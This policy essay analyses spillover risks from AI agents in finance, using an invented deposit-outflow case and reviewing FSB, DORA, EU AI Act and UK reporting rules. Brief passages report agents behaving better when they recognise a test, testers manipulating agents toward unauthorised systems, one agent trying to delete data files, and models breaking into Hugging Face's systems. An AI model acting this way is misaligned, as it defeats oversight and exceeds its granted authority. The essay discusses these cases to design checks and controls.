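Abbe and colleagues expected firms to pool their exposures voluntarily because doing so costs little and benefits everyone. They pointed to Markit, a consortium founded in 2001 through which dealers shared credit derivative prices. That expectation is more reasonable for a quick calculation than for a sandbox that takes weeks of staff time. The dealers also got useful prices in return, whereas a wholesaler that joins a sandbox might get only a list of its own agent's faults. Reid and colleagues propose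 making joint tests a condition of taking part in a marketplace or trading agreement. Public funding, as with ARIA's Arena, removes most of the cost, but firms with the riskiest agents may still stay away unless someone requires them to take part.

Even firms that take part may enter an agent that differs from the one they deploy. They might enter a more cautious version to pass, or update the agent a week later. The operator can make firms sign a record of the version they entered and test again after any change.

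A replay is a stronger check. The operator gives the test agent 1,000 real orders from the firm's log and compares its decisions with those of the deployed agent. Since agents vary from run to run, the operator first needs to know how often the deployed agent makes the same decision when given the same order again. If it repeats its own decisions 98% of the time and the test agent matches them 97% of the time, the two are probably similar. If the test agent matches only 80% of the time, the firm needs to explain the difference.

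Some agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some runs that it is being tested and in others that it is in real use, with everything else unchanged. A difference in behaviour would be a warning, but finding none is only weak reassurance, because a capable agent may not believe what it is told.

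## How one institution can carry out an assessment, step by step

Testing several firms' agents together is expensive, so a deployer first needs to identify which of its agents could do serious harm outside the organisation and what limits might prevent it. It can do much of this itself by using a spreadsheet and asking its suppliers a few difficult questions.

A financial firm can start with the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It put 12 voluntary practices out for consultation in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices describe how a firm should govern and manage its own AI, with much less on harm to other organisations,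 so several of the steps below are inferences from the models and experiments already described.

| Step | What the deployer does | Published guidance or inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists its agents and what each has authority to do | Published |
| 2 | Maps counterparties, suppliers and shared markets | Published for suppliers; mostly inferred for the rest |
| 3 | Judges materiality by size, speed, reversibility and substitutes | Published for harm to the firm and its customers; inferred for harm to others |
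| 4 | Writes scenarios | Published for cyberattacks; inferred for other spillovers |
| 5 | Estimates the spillovers | Inferred |
| 6 | Chooses limits | Published for the kinds of limit; inferred for how tight to set them |
| 7 | Decides whether to deploy | Published, except for the weight of outsiders' losses |
| 8 | Reassesses after a change | Published for changes inside the firm; inferred for changes outside it |

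In this invented example, a savings platform lets AI agents move its customers' money to whichever bank offers the best mix of interest and safety. At one bank, 40,000 of the platform's customers keep an average of £20,000 each, or £800 million in total. The bank has £1 billion in liquid reserves, meaning cash and assets it can turn into cash at once.

### Listing agents and mapping connections

Some large banks already keep a central inventory of their AI systems, as the FSB describes. For agents, they may also record an identifier, the tools the agent can use and the limits the bank has approved for it. An assessor looking for spillovers should record what an agent's credentials allow as well as what its instructions tell it to do, because an agent that misreads its instructions can still make only the payments that the payment system accepts.

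The platform's entry might look like this:

- The agents read interest rates and a news feed about banks' health.
- They can transfer up to £50,000 for any customer without asking, and they can send customers messages.
- They run on a model that the platform rents from a vendor, and the vendor can update it.
- Nothing limits the total they transfer in an hour.

The last line is already a finding, because the £50,000 limit protects each customer but does nothing to limit the total.

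The second step is to list the organisations that the agents deal with, those that supply them, and those that share a market with them. The platform deals directly with a dozen banks and a payment company. Its suppliers are the model vendor and the news feed. The other savings platforms in its market are the hardest to list, because it has no dealings with them. The FSB suggests recording an AI system's dependencies and the customers and market participants it affects, but gives no method for finding firms like these.

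Suppose five platforms each have £800 million at the bank, and their agents all use the same model and news feed. No party knows all of this. The bank knows that it holds £4 billion from five platforms, but not that their agents share a model and news feed. The vendor knows who rents its model, but not where they keep their deposits. Each platform knows only about its own deposit.

The platform can ask the bank how much of its money comes through similar platforms, and ask the vendor how many of those platforms use the model for this job. Both may refuse. GFMA (2026), a global association of large financial firms, complained in its July response to the FSB that AI suppliers often know far more than the firms that depend on them, and that those firms may lack the bargaining power to demand answers. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked the FSB to make common dependencies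 easier to measure. Until then, the platform may have to work with a range of one to five, or propose that the platforms total their deposits using the private method that hides each firm's figure.

### Judging what matters to others

In its June draft, the FSB defines the materiality of an AI system by its importance to the firm's viability, critical operations and key legal obligations. It defines risk by the harm the system could do to the firm or its customers. The deposit agents would rate highly for materiality, since moving deposits is the platform's whole business. But the bank's loss would not raise either rating, because the bank is neither the platform nor its customer.

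To judge whether the effect is material for the bank, the assessor can compare its size with what the bank can absorb, and its speed with the time the bank needs to react. If the agents move 30% of the deposits, the bank loses £240 million, or 24% of its reserves. The agents could finish in an hour, while the bank's staff might need several hours to sell bonds or arrange a loan.

The other two questions are about recovery. The transfers are reversible in a narrow sense, because the platform could return the money the next day. But the bank could not reverse the sale of bonds at a loss or the rumour that it was in trouble. It could replace the lost deposits, for example with loans from other banks or the central bank, as long as it had assets ready to pledge. The small dairy that the wholesaler's agent failed to pay had no comparable substitute, so €20,000 was material to it.

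Someone then has to set a threshold for what counts as material. GFMA argues that firms are best placed to decide this, and that they should take account of possible effects on the market. It opposes fixed thresholds because they would conflict with flexible guidance. Letting firms decide is reasonable for harm to the firm itself, but it can fail badly for shared harm. If each of the five platforms treats anything below 25% of a bank's reserves as immaterial, each will find that its own 24% needs no action, even though together they would take 120% of the reserves.

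A simple correction is to divide the amount the bank can absorb by the number of firms that might act together. If each of N equal firms stays below 1/N of that amount, their total stays below the bank's limit. For five platforms the threshold is 20%, so the agents' 24% would be material. If the assessor doesn't know N, a cautious guess is better than assuming N is 1.

This screening also shows which agents need no further work. An agent that summarises meetings and cannot reach any outside system needs only a line in the inventory, which should address GFMA's concern that low-risk uses would require as much paperwork as dangerous ones. The FSB warns that an agent doing a minor task may still be able to reach sensitive systems and cause great harm, so the screening should be based on each agent's access rather than the importance of its task.

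### Writing scenarios

The FSB's practices call for scenarios mainly in cyber exercises. The platform also needs some in which nobody attacks it. Three would cover most of the ground:

1. A rival bank raises its interest rate by half a percentage point, and the agents move money there as intended.
2. The news feed wrongly reports that the bank is in trouble, and the agents move money to protect their customers.
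3. The agents stop for three days, and customers who rely on them cannot get at money they need.

The institution has to judge how extreme to make each scenario. GFMA accepts "severe but plausible" scenarios for cyber planning but warns that too much attention to extreme ones could draw money away from basic security. The same concern applies to scenarios about agents, because almost any precaution would seem justified if the institution assumed that every agent empties every account. A fair test is whether each step in the scenario has happened somewhere or appeared in an experiment.

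The second scenario is fairly plausible. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day without using AI agents. In simulations, trading agents have moved prices the wrong way after reading the same false commentary. Moving 30% in an hour goes further than either case, so that figure remains an assumption.

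### Estimating the outflow

If N equal platforms each hold D at the bank and their agents move a share f, the bank loses:

Outflow = N × D × f

With D at £800 million, the outflow in millions of pounds is:

| Share moved | 1 platform | 3 platforms | 4 platforms | 5 platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 240 | 320 | 400 |
| 20% | 160 | 480 | 640 | 800 |
| 30% | 240 | 720 | 960 | 1,200 |
| 40% | 320 | 960 | 1,280 | 1,600 |

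One platform cannot exhaust the bank's £1 billion even if its agents move every pound. Five platforms exhaust it once they move more than 25%, and at 30% the bank is £200 million short. Four platforms moving 30% take £960 million, which the bank can just pay. An assessor who looked at one platform alone would correctly conclude that its agents couldn't bring down the bank by themselves, but would miss the shortfall that five platforms can cause together.

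The table also shows where to look for better information. The platform could spend months refining its forecast of how much its own agents would move and still not know whether to multiply that figure by one or by five. One answer from the vendor might improve the estimate more than all that work.

Platforms that use the same model and news feed may still respond differently. If three platforms move 30%, while the other two have more cautious customers and move 5%, the bank loses £800 million and survives. But if other savers notice the outflow and withdraw £50 million, four platforms moving 30% are enough to exhaust the reserves.

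The speed of the outflow matters as much as the amount. Suppose the bank can raise another £100 million an hour by selling bonds and borrowing. If £1.2 billion leaves in one hour, the bank is £100 million short. If the same sum leaves evenly over two hours, the bank has just enough to pay, and if it leaves over a full working day, the bank has hundreds of millions left.

The assessor should also count the benefits. In the first scenario, customers who move £1.2 billion for an extra half a percentage point earn £6 million more in interest a year. The money also stays in the banking system, and the banks that receive it could lend it back to the first one, though they might hesitate if they had read the same alarming report. A bank that runs out of cash may still be solvent, in which case a central bank can lend to it. The assessor should therefore describe the result as a severe shortage of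 cash, not as the certain failure of a bank.

### Choosing limits that would help

The FSB suggests that agents that handle money should need human approval above a certain value, have no direct access to payment systems, and have their actions recorded. JPMorgan Chase's response to the FSB listed similar controls, including minimal access, referral of riskier actions to a person, and circuit breakers. The bank can use the estimate to work out which of these controls would protect it and how tight they need to be.

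The next table gives the lowest amount of cash the bank would have at any point, in millions of pounds. A negative number is a shortfall. The bank starts with £1 billion in cash and raises another £100 million an hour. No customer has more than £50,000 there, and all transfers without an hourly cap leave in the first hour.

| Limit on each platform | 30% moved, all five adopt it | 30% moved, one adopts it | 40% moved, all five adopt it | 40% moved, one adopts it |
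|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −100 | −500 | −500 |
| Human approval of any transfer above £50,000 | −100 | −100 | −500 | −500 |
| No more than £600 million held at the bank | 200 | −40 | −100 | −420 |
| No more than £40 million an hour out of the bank | 400 | 100 | 200 | −220 |

The approval rule does nothing, because the £240 million leaves in 12,000 transfers of about £20,000 each. Lowering the threshold to £10,000 would catch most of them, but at two minutes per transfer, staff would need about 400 hours to approve them. A threshold on the hourly total would require only one decision, made by someone who could see that £240 million was about to leave one bank.

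The ceiling on holdings helps if every platform adopts it, but it does not protect the bank against the larger outflow. The hourly cap works best. One platform's cap is enough to save the bank at 30%, because the total was only slightly too high, but at 40% it falls far short and the other platforms need to slow down as well.

The cap costs customers very little in ordinary times. A saver moving £20,000 for an extra half a percentage point of interest loses about 27 pence if the transfer takes a day longer. A delay could cost much more if the bank is failing and the saver has more there than deposit insurance covers, so the cap should apply to transfers that the agents start themselves and not to a customer's own request for money. The cap also works better if the platform picks the order of transfers at random. If it served the earliest requests first, agents would have a reason to leave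 sooner to get ahead in the queue.

The remedy for the false news report is less disruptive. The platform could require confirmation from a second source before its agents move more than a few million pounds out of one bank because of bad news. This rule would not slow the agents' response to a better interest rate, but it would fail if the second source had copied the first.

The bank has a contract with each of the five platforms, so it could write the same hourly cap into all five contracts, which no single platform could do. This would probably also raise fewer questions under competition law than an agreement among the rival platforms. The bank could also hold more reserves against deposits that agents control. It would need to know how the agents work to do either, and it can learn this from a platform that has done an assessment.

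### Deciding, and deciding again

The FSB distinguishes the risk before controls from the risk that remains after them. For the platform, £240 million could leave the bank in an hour without controls, and £40 million could with the cap. People who did not build the agents should decide whether that is acceptable, and they should write down what they would accept before they see the results, because it is otherwise easy to justify any result.

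Firms sometimes hold back a system. The FSB describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model it had built for its trading business, because in tests the model did not consistently beat the existing one. But that bank was protecting its own profits. The platform has less reason to be strict, because a rival without a cap could advertise that its customers get their money out first.

The platform could defensibly deploy the agents with the hourly cap and the second source, tell the bank what the agents can do, and ask it to apply the same cap to the other platforms. If the bank declined, the platform could reduce the amount it held there, or let the agents recommend large movements without carrying them out. Refusing to deploy the agents would deny customers the extra interest, and the other four platforms' £960 million could still move as easily as before.

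The decision rests on facts that can change, so the assessment should be repeated. The FSB recommends reassessing a system at regular intervals, after incidents, when its performance declines, and when the firm extends it to critical operations. A new model version should also trigger a new assessment, and so should any new authority, such as permission to move larger sums or open accounts at new banks. The FSB warns that suppliers may replace the underlying model without adequate notice, so the platform should negotiate for notice.

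Changes outside the firm are easier to miss. Suppose four platforms use the model when the first one does its assessment. At 30% the bank can pay, with £40 million in reserves to spare. If a fifth platform signs up with the vendor, the total rises to £1.2 billion, which is more than the bank can pay. Nothing has changed at the first platform, so none of its internal triggers would go off. It can guard against this by recording the number of platforms at which its conclusion would change, here five, and asking the vendor for the current number every quarter.

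### What the published guidance asks about outsiders

The FSB recognises that AI could cause trouble beyond a single firm. Its June draft lists reliance on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour among firms as risks, and mentions that agents may interact in unforeseen ways. But its definitions of materiality and risk, which determine how much scrutiny a system gets, do not cover effects on anyone outside the firm.

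The reported changes in the final version mostly tighten a firm's control over its own agents. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", wording GFMA had objected to, and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026) reports that the final version introduces "least agency", the principle of giving an agent only the authority and access its task requires. Such rules could protect the bank too, but only if the platform chose a trigger based on the total leaving one bank, because a trigger based on a single customer's transfer would meet the guidance and still leave the bank exposed.

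The practices are not binding. 葉, citing the law firm Skadden, notes that the FSB's members include 71 authorities from 25 jurisdictions, so the practices are still likely to influence what supervisors expect.

GFMA would leave part of the problem to those authorities. It argues that dependence on a handful of AI suppliers is a risk to the whole system, which the FSB should not expect individual firms to manage. It does see firms' own practices as a foundation for studying correlated failures and herding. GFMA's members would bear the cost of stricter duties, but it is right that a firm has limited knowledge of how much others depend on the same supplier. Even so, the platform can see that an hourly cap would help without knowing how many other clients the vendor has.

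Singapore's framework for agentic AI, issued in January 2026, covers all industries and advises organisations to limit an agent's authority before deployment, taking into account whether its actions can be reversed. A spillover assessment should also consider reversibility, although the framework is mainly about an organisation's control of its own agents and its duties to their users. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026) reports that in October the country's financial regulator issued separate AI guidelines, which let firms adopt different approaches in proportion to their risks. The approach a firm adopts will therefore depend on whether it counts risks to others as well as to itself.

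Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk profile for AI agents in February 2026 that builds on the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The profile covers the whole system around a model, including how agents affect one another, so it comes closer to addressing the deposit problem. But a deployer would still have to work out how much cash a particular bank can afford to lose.

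*Frontier and agentic AI*, a late-2026 paper by Dubai's financial regulator (the DFSA) on resilience to cyberattacks, describes the collective problem most directly. It points out that a variety of direct suppliers can hide a dependency they share, and that actions which protect one institution can make a disruption worse when many institutions take them together. Moving savers' money out of a doubtful bank is one such action. The DFSA concludes that no single firm or jurisdiction can fully assess either problem. The paper is research and creates no duties.

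### Actions that nobody can list in advance

The procedure begins with a list of what each agent may do, but a general-purpose agent can do far too much to list. An agent with ten tools has a million possible six-step sequences, before counting the amounts, recipients and wording it could choose at each step. The FSB acknowledges that some agents have proved capable of things nobody designed or expected them to do. DIGIT reports that in one FSB case study, a large life insurer's testers could manipulate agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

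The objection rules out any assessment that depends on predicting actions, but an assessor can often put an upper limit on the result without predicting how the agent will reach it. If the platform has no idea what its agents might do, it can replace the 30% with 100%. Its agents could then take £800 million out of the bank in an hour, and two such platforms would exhaust the reserves. If the payment system enforces a cap of £40 million an hour, the agents can take out no more than that, however strange their reasoning, which is the main argument for giving them narrower authority.

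A cap on the agents' transfers does not limit withdrawals that customers make themselves. The platform's agents can also send messages, and if they told 40,000 customers that their bank looked unsafe, those customers might withdraw the money. The assessor should therefore go through the agents' tools one by one and identify the worst harm the agents could do to others with each. This is manageable because the agents have far fewer tools than possible actions. Here the remedy would be to let the agents draft such messages but not send them.

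Agents may also gain authority that nobody gave them, as the OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The limits should therefore sit outside the agent's reach, for example with the payment company, and people should try to make a test copy of the agent break them. Narrow authority also makes an agent less useful. An agent that may only move money between two approved banks is safer than one that can search the whole market, but its customers will miss some of the best rates.

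A second answer is to have a person approve the agent's plan before it acts. The platform's agent might propose moving £240 million from one bank to another over eight hours to get a better rate. A person can judge that proposal in minutes, and software can block any transfer that isn't part of it. The FSB describes a similar approach at a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for signs of fraud. Staff couldn't review that many signals, but they can review the new detection rules the bank's agent proposes, and must approve them before use. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in a year.

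Approval becomes a formality if people accept everything the agent proposes. The FSB suggests checking how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. The platform could also occasionally insert an obviously bad plan to see whether reviewers notice. Even careful reviewers cannot solve the collective problem, because the reviewers at five platforms might each approve a sensible plan to move £240 million without knowing about the other four.

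The third answer is staged release, in which the deployer gives the agent a little authority at first and adds more as evidence builds up. The FSB recommends supervised experiments and a pilot before full deployment. It also recommends limiting an agent's contact with outside systems until the firm is confident that the contact is safe. If the platform began with 2% of its customers, early mistakes would do little damage, because the agents would control only £16 million at the bank and moving 30% of it would take out £4.8 million.

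The pilot's small scale also hides the effect that most concerns the bank, which appears only when the sums are large and several platforms act together. And if a report alarming enough to trigger a mass withdrawal appears once every two years on average, a three-month pilot has only about a 12% chance of including one. The platform should therefore feed invented reports of this kind to a test copy of its agents at every stage, and use the results to update the share in its estimate.

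The agents may behave differently after the platform has approved and released them. GFMA, though wary of detailed rules, argues that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose abilities can change in use, and calls for continuous monitoring. For the deposit agents, the most useful measure is the total amount leaving each bank, checked every few minutes against what that bank can withstand. This single figure would rise in a mass withdrawal whether the cause was a better rate, a false report or something nobody had anticipated.

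## How findings reach the bodies that watch the whole system

A savings platform can see how much its own agents withdraw from a bank, but not how much other platforms' agents do. Adding up withdrawals across platforms is a job for a macroprudential authority, the public body responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole. In Britain, this is the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, whose main task is to identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks. In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations, and recipients must follow a recommendation or explain why they haven't.

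Suppose the platform finds that its agents and those of four similar firms could together empty a bank's reserves within hours. Its risk staff first decide whether any rule requires or allows them to report this. A supervisor at the FCA then has to recognise that the danger lies at the bank and tell the Bank of England staff who supervise that bank. Those staff then need to find out which other platforms use similar agents and which other banks hold their deposits before the Committee can judge whether the whole system is at risk.

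Four kinds of report could carry the finding, but most of them leave out something important.

| Report | Who writes it, and when | Would it carry the finding before any harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A firm, within hours or days of a disruption | No, unless the firm volunteers it as a threat |
| Register of suppliers | A firm, usually once a year | It would show a shared supplier, but not what the agents can do |
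| Forward-looking assessment | A firm or an AI developer, before or during use | Yes, if it covers outsiders' losses and somebody must send it to an authority |
| Published stability report | An authority, often twice a year | In general terms, once the authority knows about it |

An older, more general British rule also fits the case well. It requires firms authorised by the FCA to tell the regulator at once about any matter concerning them that could have serious financial consequences for the financial system or for other firms. This includes matters that may arise in the foreseeable future, so an authorised platform could not wait for the bank to run out of cash. But the rule sets no format for describing an AI agent. If five platforms each wrote to a different supervisor, the supervisors might not notice that the letters described the same bank and the same model.

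### What counts as an incident

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. A firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. It must send a fuller report within another 72 hours and a final one about a month later.

Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2024/1772* lists seven criteria for classifying an incident. One is whether the incident affected critical services. An incident that did is major if it also crosses at least two of the thresholds for the other six criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out these thresholds. Certain malicious break-ins also count as major without crossing two thresholds.

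| Criterion | Main threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of its financial counterparties; or more than 10% of a normal day's transactions |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions |
| Geographic spread | Two or more EU countries |
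| Economic impact | More than €100,000 in costs and losses |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints |
| Data | Losses that harm the firm's business or its ability to meet legal requirements |

EU lawmakers wanted these reports to help supervisors and help prevent contagion, according to a recital that GraceGRC reproduces. But the thresholds mostly measure effects on the reporting firm and its clients. One exception is that a firm must consider market efficiency when deciding whether an affected client or counterparty is especially important.

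The platform's finding fails earlier because it doesn't meet DORA's definition of an incident, which is an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's computer systems and harms its data or services. Agents that move deposits to a better rate are working as intended, and so are the bank's systems. The bank's supervisor would see the outflow in the bank's cash reports, but the reports would not show that AI agents had caused it.

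Under DORA, firms may also voluntarily report significant cyber threats that they consider relevant to the financial system. This is DORA's closest equivalent to a report made before harm, but the platform's lawyers might reasonably doubt that an agent looking for a higher interest rate is a cyber threat.

New British rules take more account of effects outside the firm. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) creates a single regime, shared with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, for reports on incidents and suppliers. It applies from 18 March 2027. In its December 2024 consultation on the reporting thresholds, the FCA proposed that firms report incidents that could endanger other market participants or confidence in the financial system, not only those that already had. The event must still be a disruption, so an agent that does what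 its owner wants is probably outside these rules too.

The Financial Stability Board has tried to make incident reports comparable across countries. Its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, published in April 2025, defines about a hundred pieces of information that authorities can request, roughly half of them optional. Countries can adopt all of it, part of it or none. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), British regulators merged their planned initial, interim and final reports into one and aligned it with international standards. A shared format makes it much easier to add up incidents across borders, but it doesn't require firms to report a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident.

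Reed and colleagues argue that after-the-fact supervision becomes ineffective for autonomous AI. Some risks arise only when products from several companies interact, so they may not appear until the agent is in use. That is a good reason to add earlier reports, but incident reports still matter because they provide the only evidence of failures nobody foresaw and can correct an assessor's guesses about how often foreseen failures happen.

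### When every report falls below the threshold

Suppose 60 payment firms in one EU country rent the same agent to screen payments for fraud. A faulty update makes it block payments for 90 minutes. Each firm has 900,000 customers, of whom 8% try to pay and can't. The fault blocks 8% of each firm's usual daily payments and costs the firm €60,000, but causes no data loss.

At each firm, 72,000 customers are affected, which is below both the 10% and 100,000 thresholds. The outage lasts less than two hours and costs each firm less than €100,000. It may well get media coverage, but that meets only one criterion, and an incident must meet two to count as major. None of the firms has to report the outage, although 4.3 million customers could not pay and the firms lost €3.6 million between them.

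The aggregation problem is that effects too small to report individually can add up to one that matters. If 60 firms each stay just below a reporting threshold of 100,000 customers, the unreported total can approach 6 million.

DORA requires a firm to add up small incidents, but only its own. According to the European supervisors' final report, as reproduced by RegAlert, a firm must check each month for incidents that have happened at least twice, have the same apparent root cause and would together meet the criteria for a major incident. If one of the 60 firms had two such outages within six months, it would have to count them together as a major incident, with 144,000 customers and €120,000 in losses. One outage at each of the 60 firms would do much more harm in total, but no equivalent rule combines incidents across firms, because no firm knows about the outages at the other 59.

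Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but make them harder to find among the other reports. If incidents become twice as common each time their size halves, cutting the cost threshold from €100,000 to €10,000 would produce about ten times as many reports. Supervisors would then have to pick out the 60 related ones from thousands of unrelated faults.

When firms depend on the same supplier, getting the information from that supplier usually takes less work than getting it from each firm. The vendor of the fraud agent knows that the fault reached all 60 clients, so one report from it could replace 60. The authority would then only need to ask the clients how many payments had failed. This does not work when firms with no common supplier act in correlated ways.

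### Registers of suppliers and the suppliers under oversight

To send that question, the authority needs to know who the clients are. Under DORA, each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for computing services. National authorities collect these registers and pass them to the European supervisors. Firms must also list important subcontractors behind critical services and record how easily they could replace a supplier. The collected registers come much closer to a map of common dependencies, which a single deployer cannot draw.

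From March 2027, British firms covered by the supplier rules must keep a similar register of material arrangements and submit it every year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting*. They must also notify regulators of new arrangements and significant changes. Regulators have good reason to want this information, because more than 40% of the incidents firms reported in 2025 were linked to outside suppliers, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA confirms new incident reporting and third party rules*.

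A register would show a common AI vendor more reliably than a common AI model. DORA's standard forms cover contracts and types of service, and don't require firms to state which model an agent runs on. Firms also submit registers only once a year, so a vendor can change the underlying model between submissions.

European supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers need direct oversight. They published their first list of critical computing suppliers on 18 November 2025 (Katten, *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*). It named 19 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but no independent AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the cloud companies rent out AI models, so supervisors may still oversee part of that business. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts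 about how much control European regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

Britain began later, when the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the number to stay small, though the law sets no limit.

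The designated suppliers have duties that would have helped in the fraud agent's case. They must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can require them to run scenario tests, assess themselves and undergo outside expert reviews. A scenario test is a forward-looking assessment, and the supplier running it knows how many clients it has.

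But the regulators oversee only the resilience of these services. This matters particularly for BlackRock, whose Aladdin platform helps many institutions manage investments. Regulators can ask whether Aladdin would keep running during a cyberattack. Even if it ran perfectly, the market would still fall if it led many users to sell the same bonds. The regime is therefore well suited to supplier failures, but much less suited to errors that every copy of a model makes while the service works normally.

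Oversight of vendors may also give their client firms a false sense of safety. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* stresses that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. A wholesaler's vendor gets no such oversight unless it also serves the financial sector on a very large scale.

### What AI developers must report

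AI laws place most of their reporting duties on the companies that build models or systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must report such disruption within two days. A blackout that engineers repair by evening may not count, because it is reversible.

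The EU has postponed the main rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act until December 2027, so this duty covers little yet. Even after those rules take effect, it will not cover the wholesaler's payment agent, because that is not a listed use.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties. They must assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time they release the model, so the office can receive an assessment before any harm occurs.

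California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar structure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

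Those summaries are forward-looking and go to a public body, but the law defines catastrophic risk very narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve one of a few dangers, such as help with weapons, certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A bank's loss of £1.2 billion in deposits is not property damage, and the agents that moved the money committed no crime.

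### Whether EU law frames systemic risk too narrowly

A wider legal definition may not solve this. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. They add that as better models appear, an older one can stop being classified as a systemic risk even though as many people rely on it as before. The payment agents of 200 wholesalers could run on that older model for years.

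They also criticise the requirement that a risk have a significant impact on the Union market, which suits a financial crisis but is a poor fit for discrimination or damage to public debate. Instead of the Act's approach, they distinguish risks from a single model, from several models that fail together, from AI built into large platforms, and from AI built into institutions such as banks and courts. Correlated failures among many firms' agents would be an obvious example of the second kind.

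Hacker and colleagues think another EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. These companies must assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and minors. This list is broader in many ways, but a small dairy that loses its customers because of an agent's error on a large marketplace does not fit easily into any of these categories. The Digital Services Act would therefore also be a poor channel for most spillovers between firms.

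Some critics see the AI Act's "systemic risk" label as a precaution under uncertainty, rather than a claim to have found threats to a particular system's stability. On that view, financial law should deal with financial stability and the AI Act with dangerous capabilities. Palumbo worries that the concept of systemic risk is already so vague that it gives officials a lot of political discretion, which a broader definition could make worse. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario point out that different disciplines can identify systemic risks in incompatible ways, with no principled method for choosing between them.

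The replies are right that a definition needs limits. Hacker and colleagues offer a sensible compromise in which the law defines systemic risk broadly and states separately which models carry legal duties. The law would then not imply that older models are harmless, and regulators would still have a rule they can apply easily.

The compromise alone would not get the savings platform's finding to an authority, though, because the Act places the duty to assess systemic risk on the model's developer, who doesn't know which bank holds the deposits or how quickly it can raise cash. The Code of Practice already tells developers to consider how fast a risk spreads, whether its effects compound and how hard they are to reverse. These are the right questions, but deployers can answer more of them than developers can for this kind of harm.

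### Six fields that an authority could add up

An authority would not need each deployer's whole assessment. For every agent that can move large sums, it could collect a short record with six fields:

- The model it runs on, including the version.
- The supplier, identified by a standard code rather than a trading name.
- Its authority, meaning the most it can do without a person's approval.
- The volume of money, orders or power it manages.
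- The trigger that would make it act on a large scale.
- The speed at which it could finish.

The following invented records describe five firms whose agents hold bonds issued by the same company. Sums are in millions of euros. Suppose firms have to report only agents that can sell more than €250 million without approval. Under that rule, none of the five would normally report.

| Firm | Model | Supplier | Volume managed | Can sell without approval | Trigger | Time to sell |
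|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | P | V1 | 400 | 120 | Credit downgrade | 1 hour |
| Fund manager | P | V2 | 500 | 150 | Credit downgrade | 1 hour |
| Company treasury | P | V1 | 90 | 90 | Credit downgrade | 3 hours |
| Pension fund | Q | V3 | 1,000 | 200 | Credit downgrade | 10 hours |
| Bank | P | V2 | 300 | 100 | Rise in interest rates | 1 hour |

The agents can sell only €660 million without approval, so the total volume of €2,290 million greatly overstates the danger. Agents that respond to a downgrade account for €560 million of the €660 million. If they sell at an even pace, they will sell 120 + 150 + 30 + 20 = €320 million in the first hour. If the market can absorb only €300 million an hour, the authority has found a problem that no single report would have shown.

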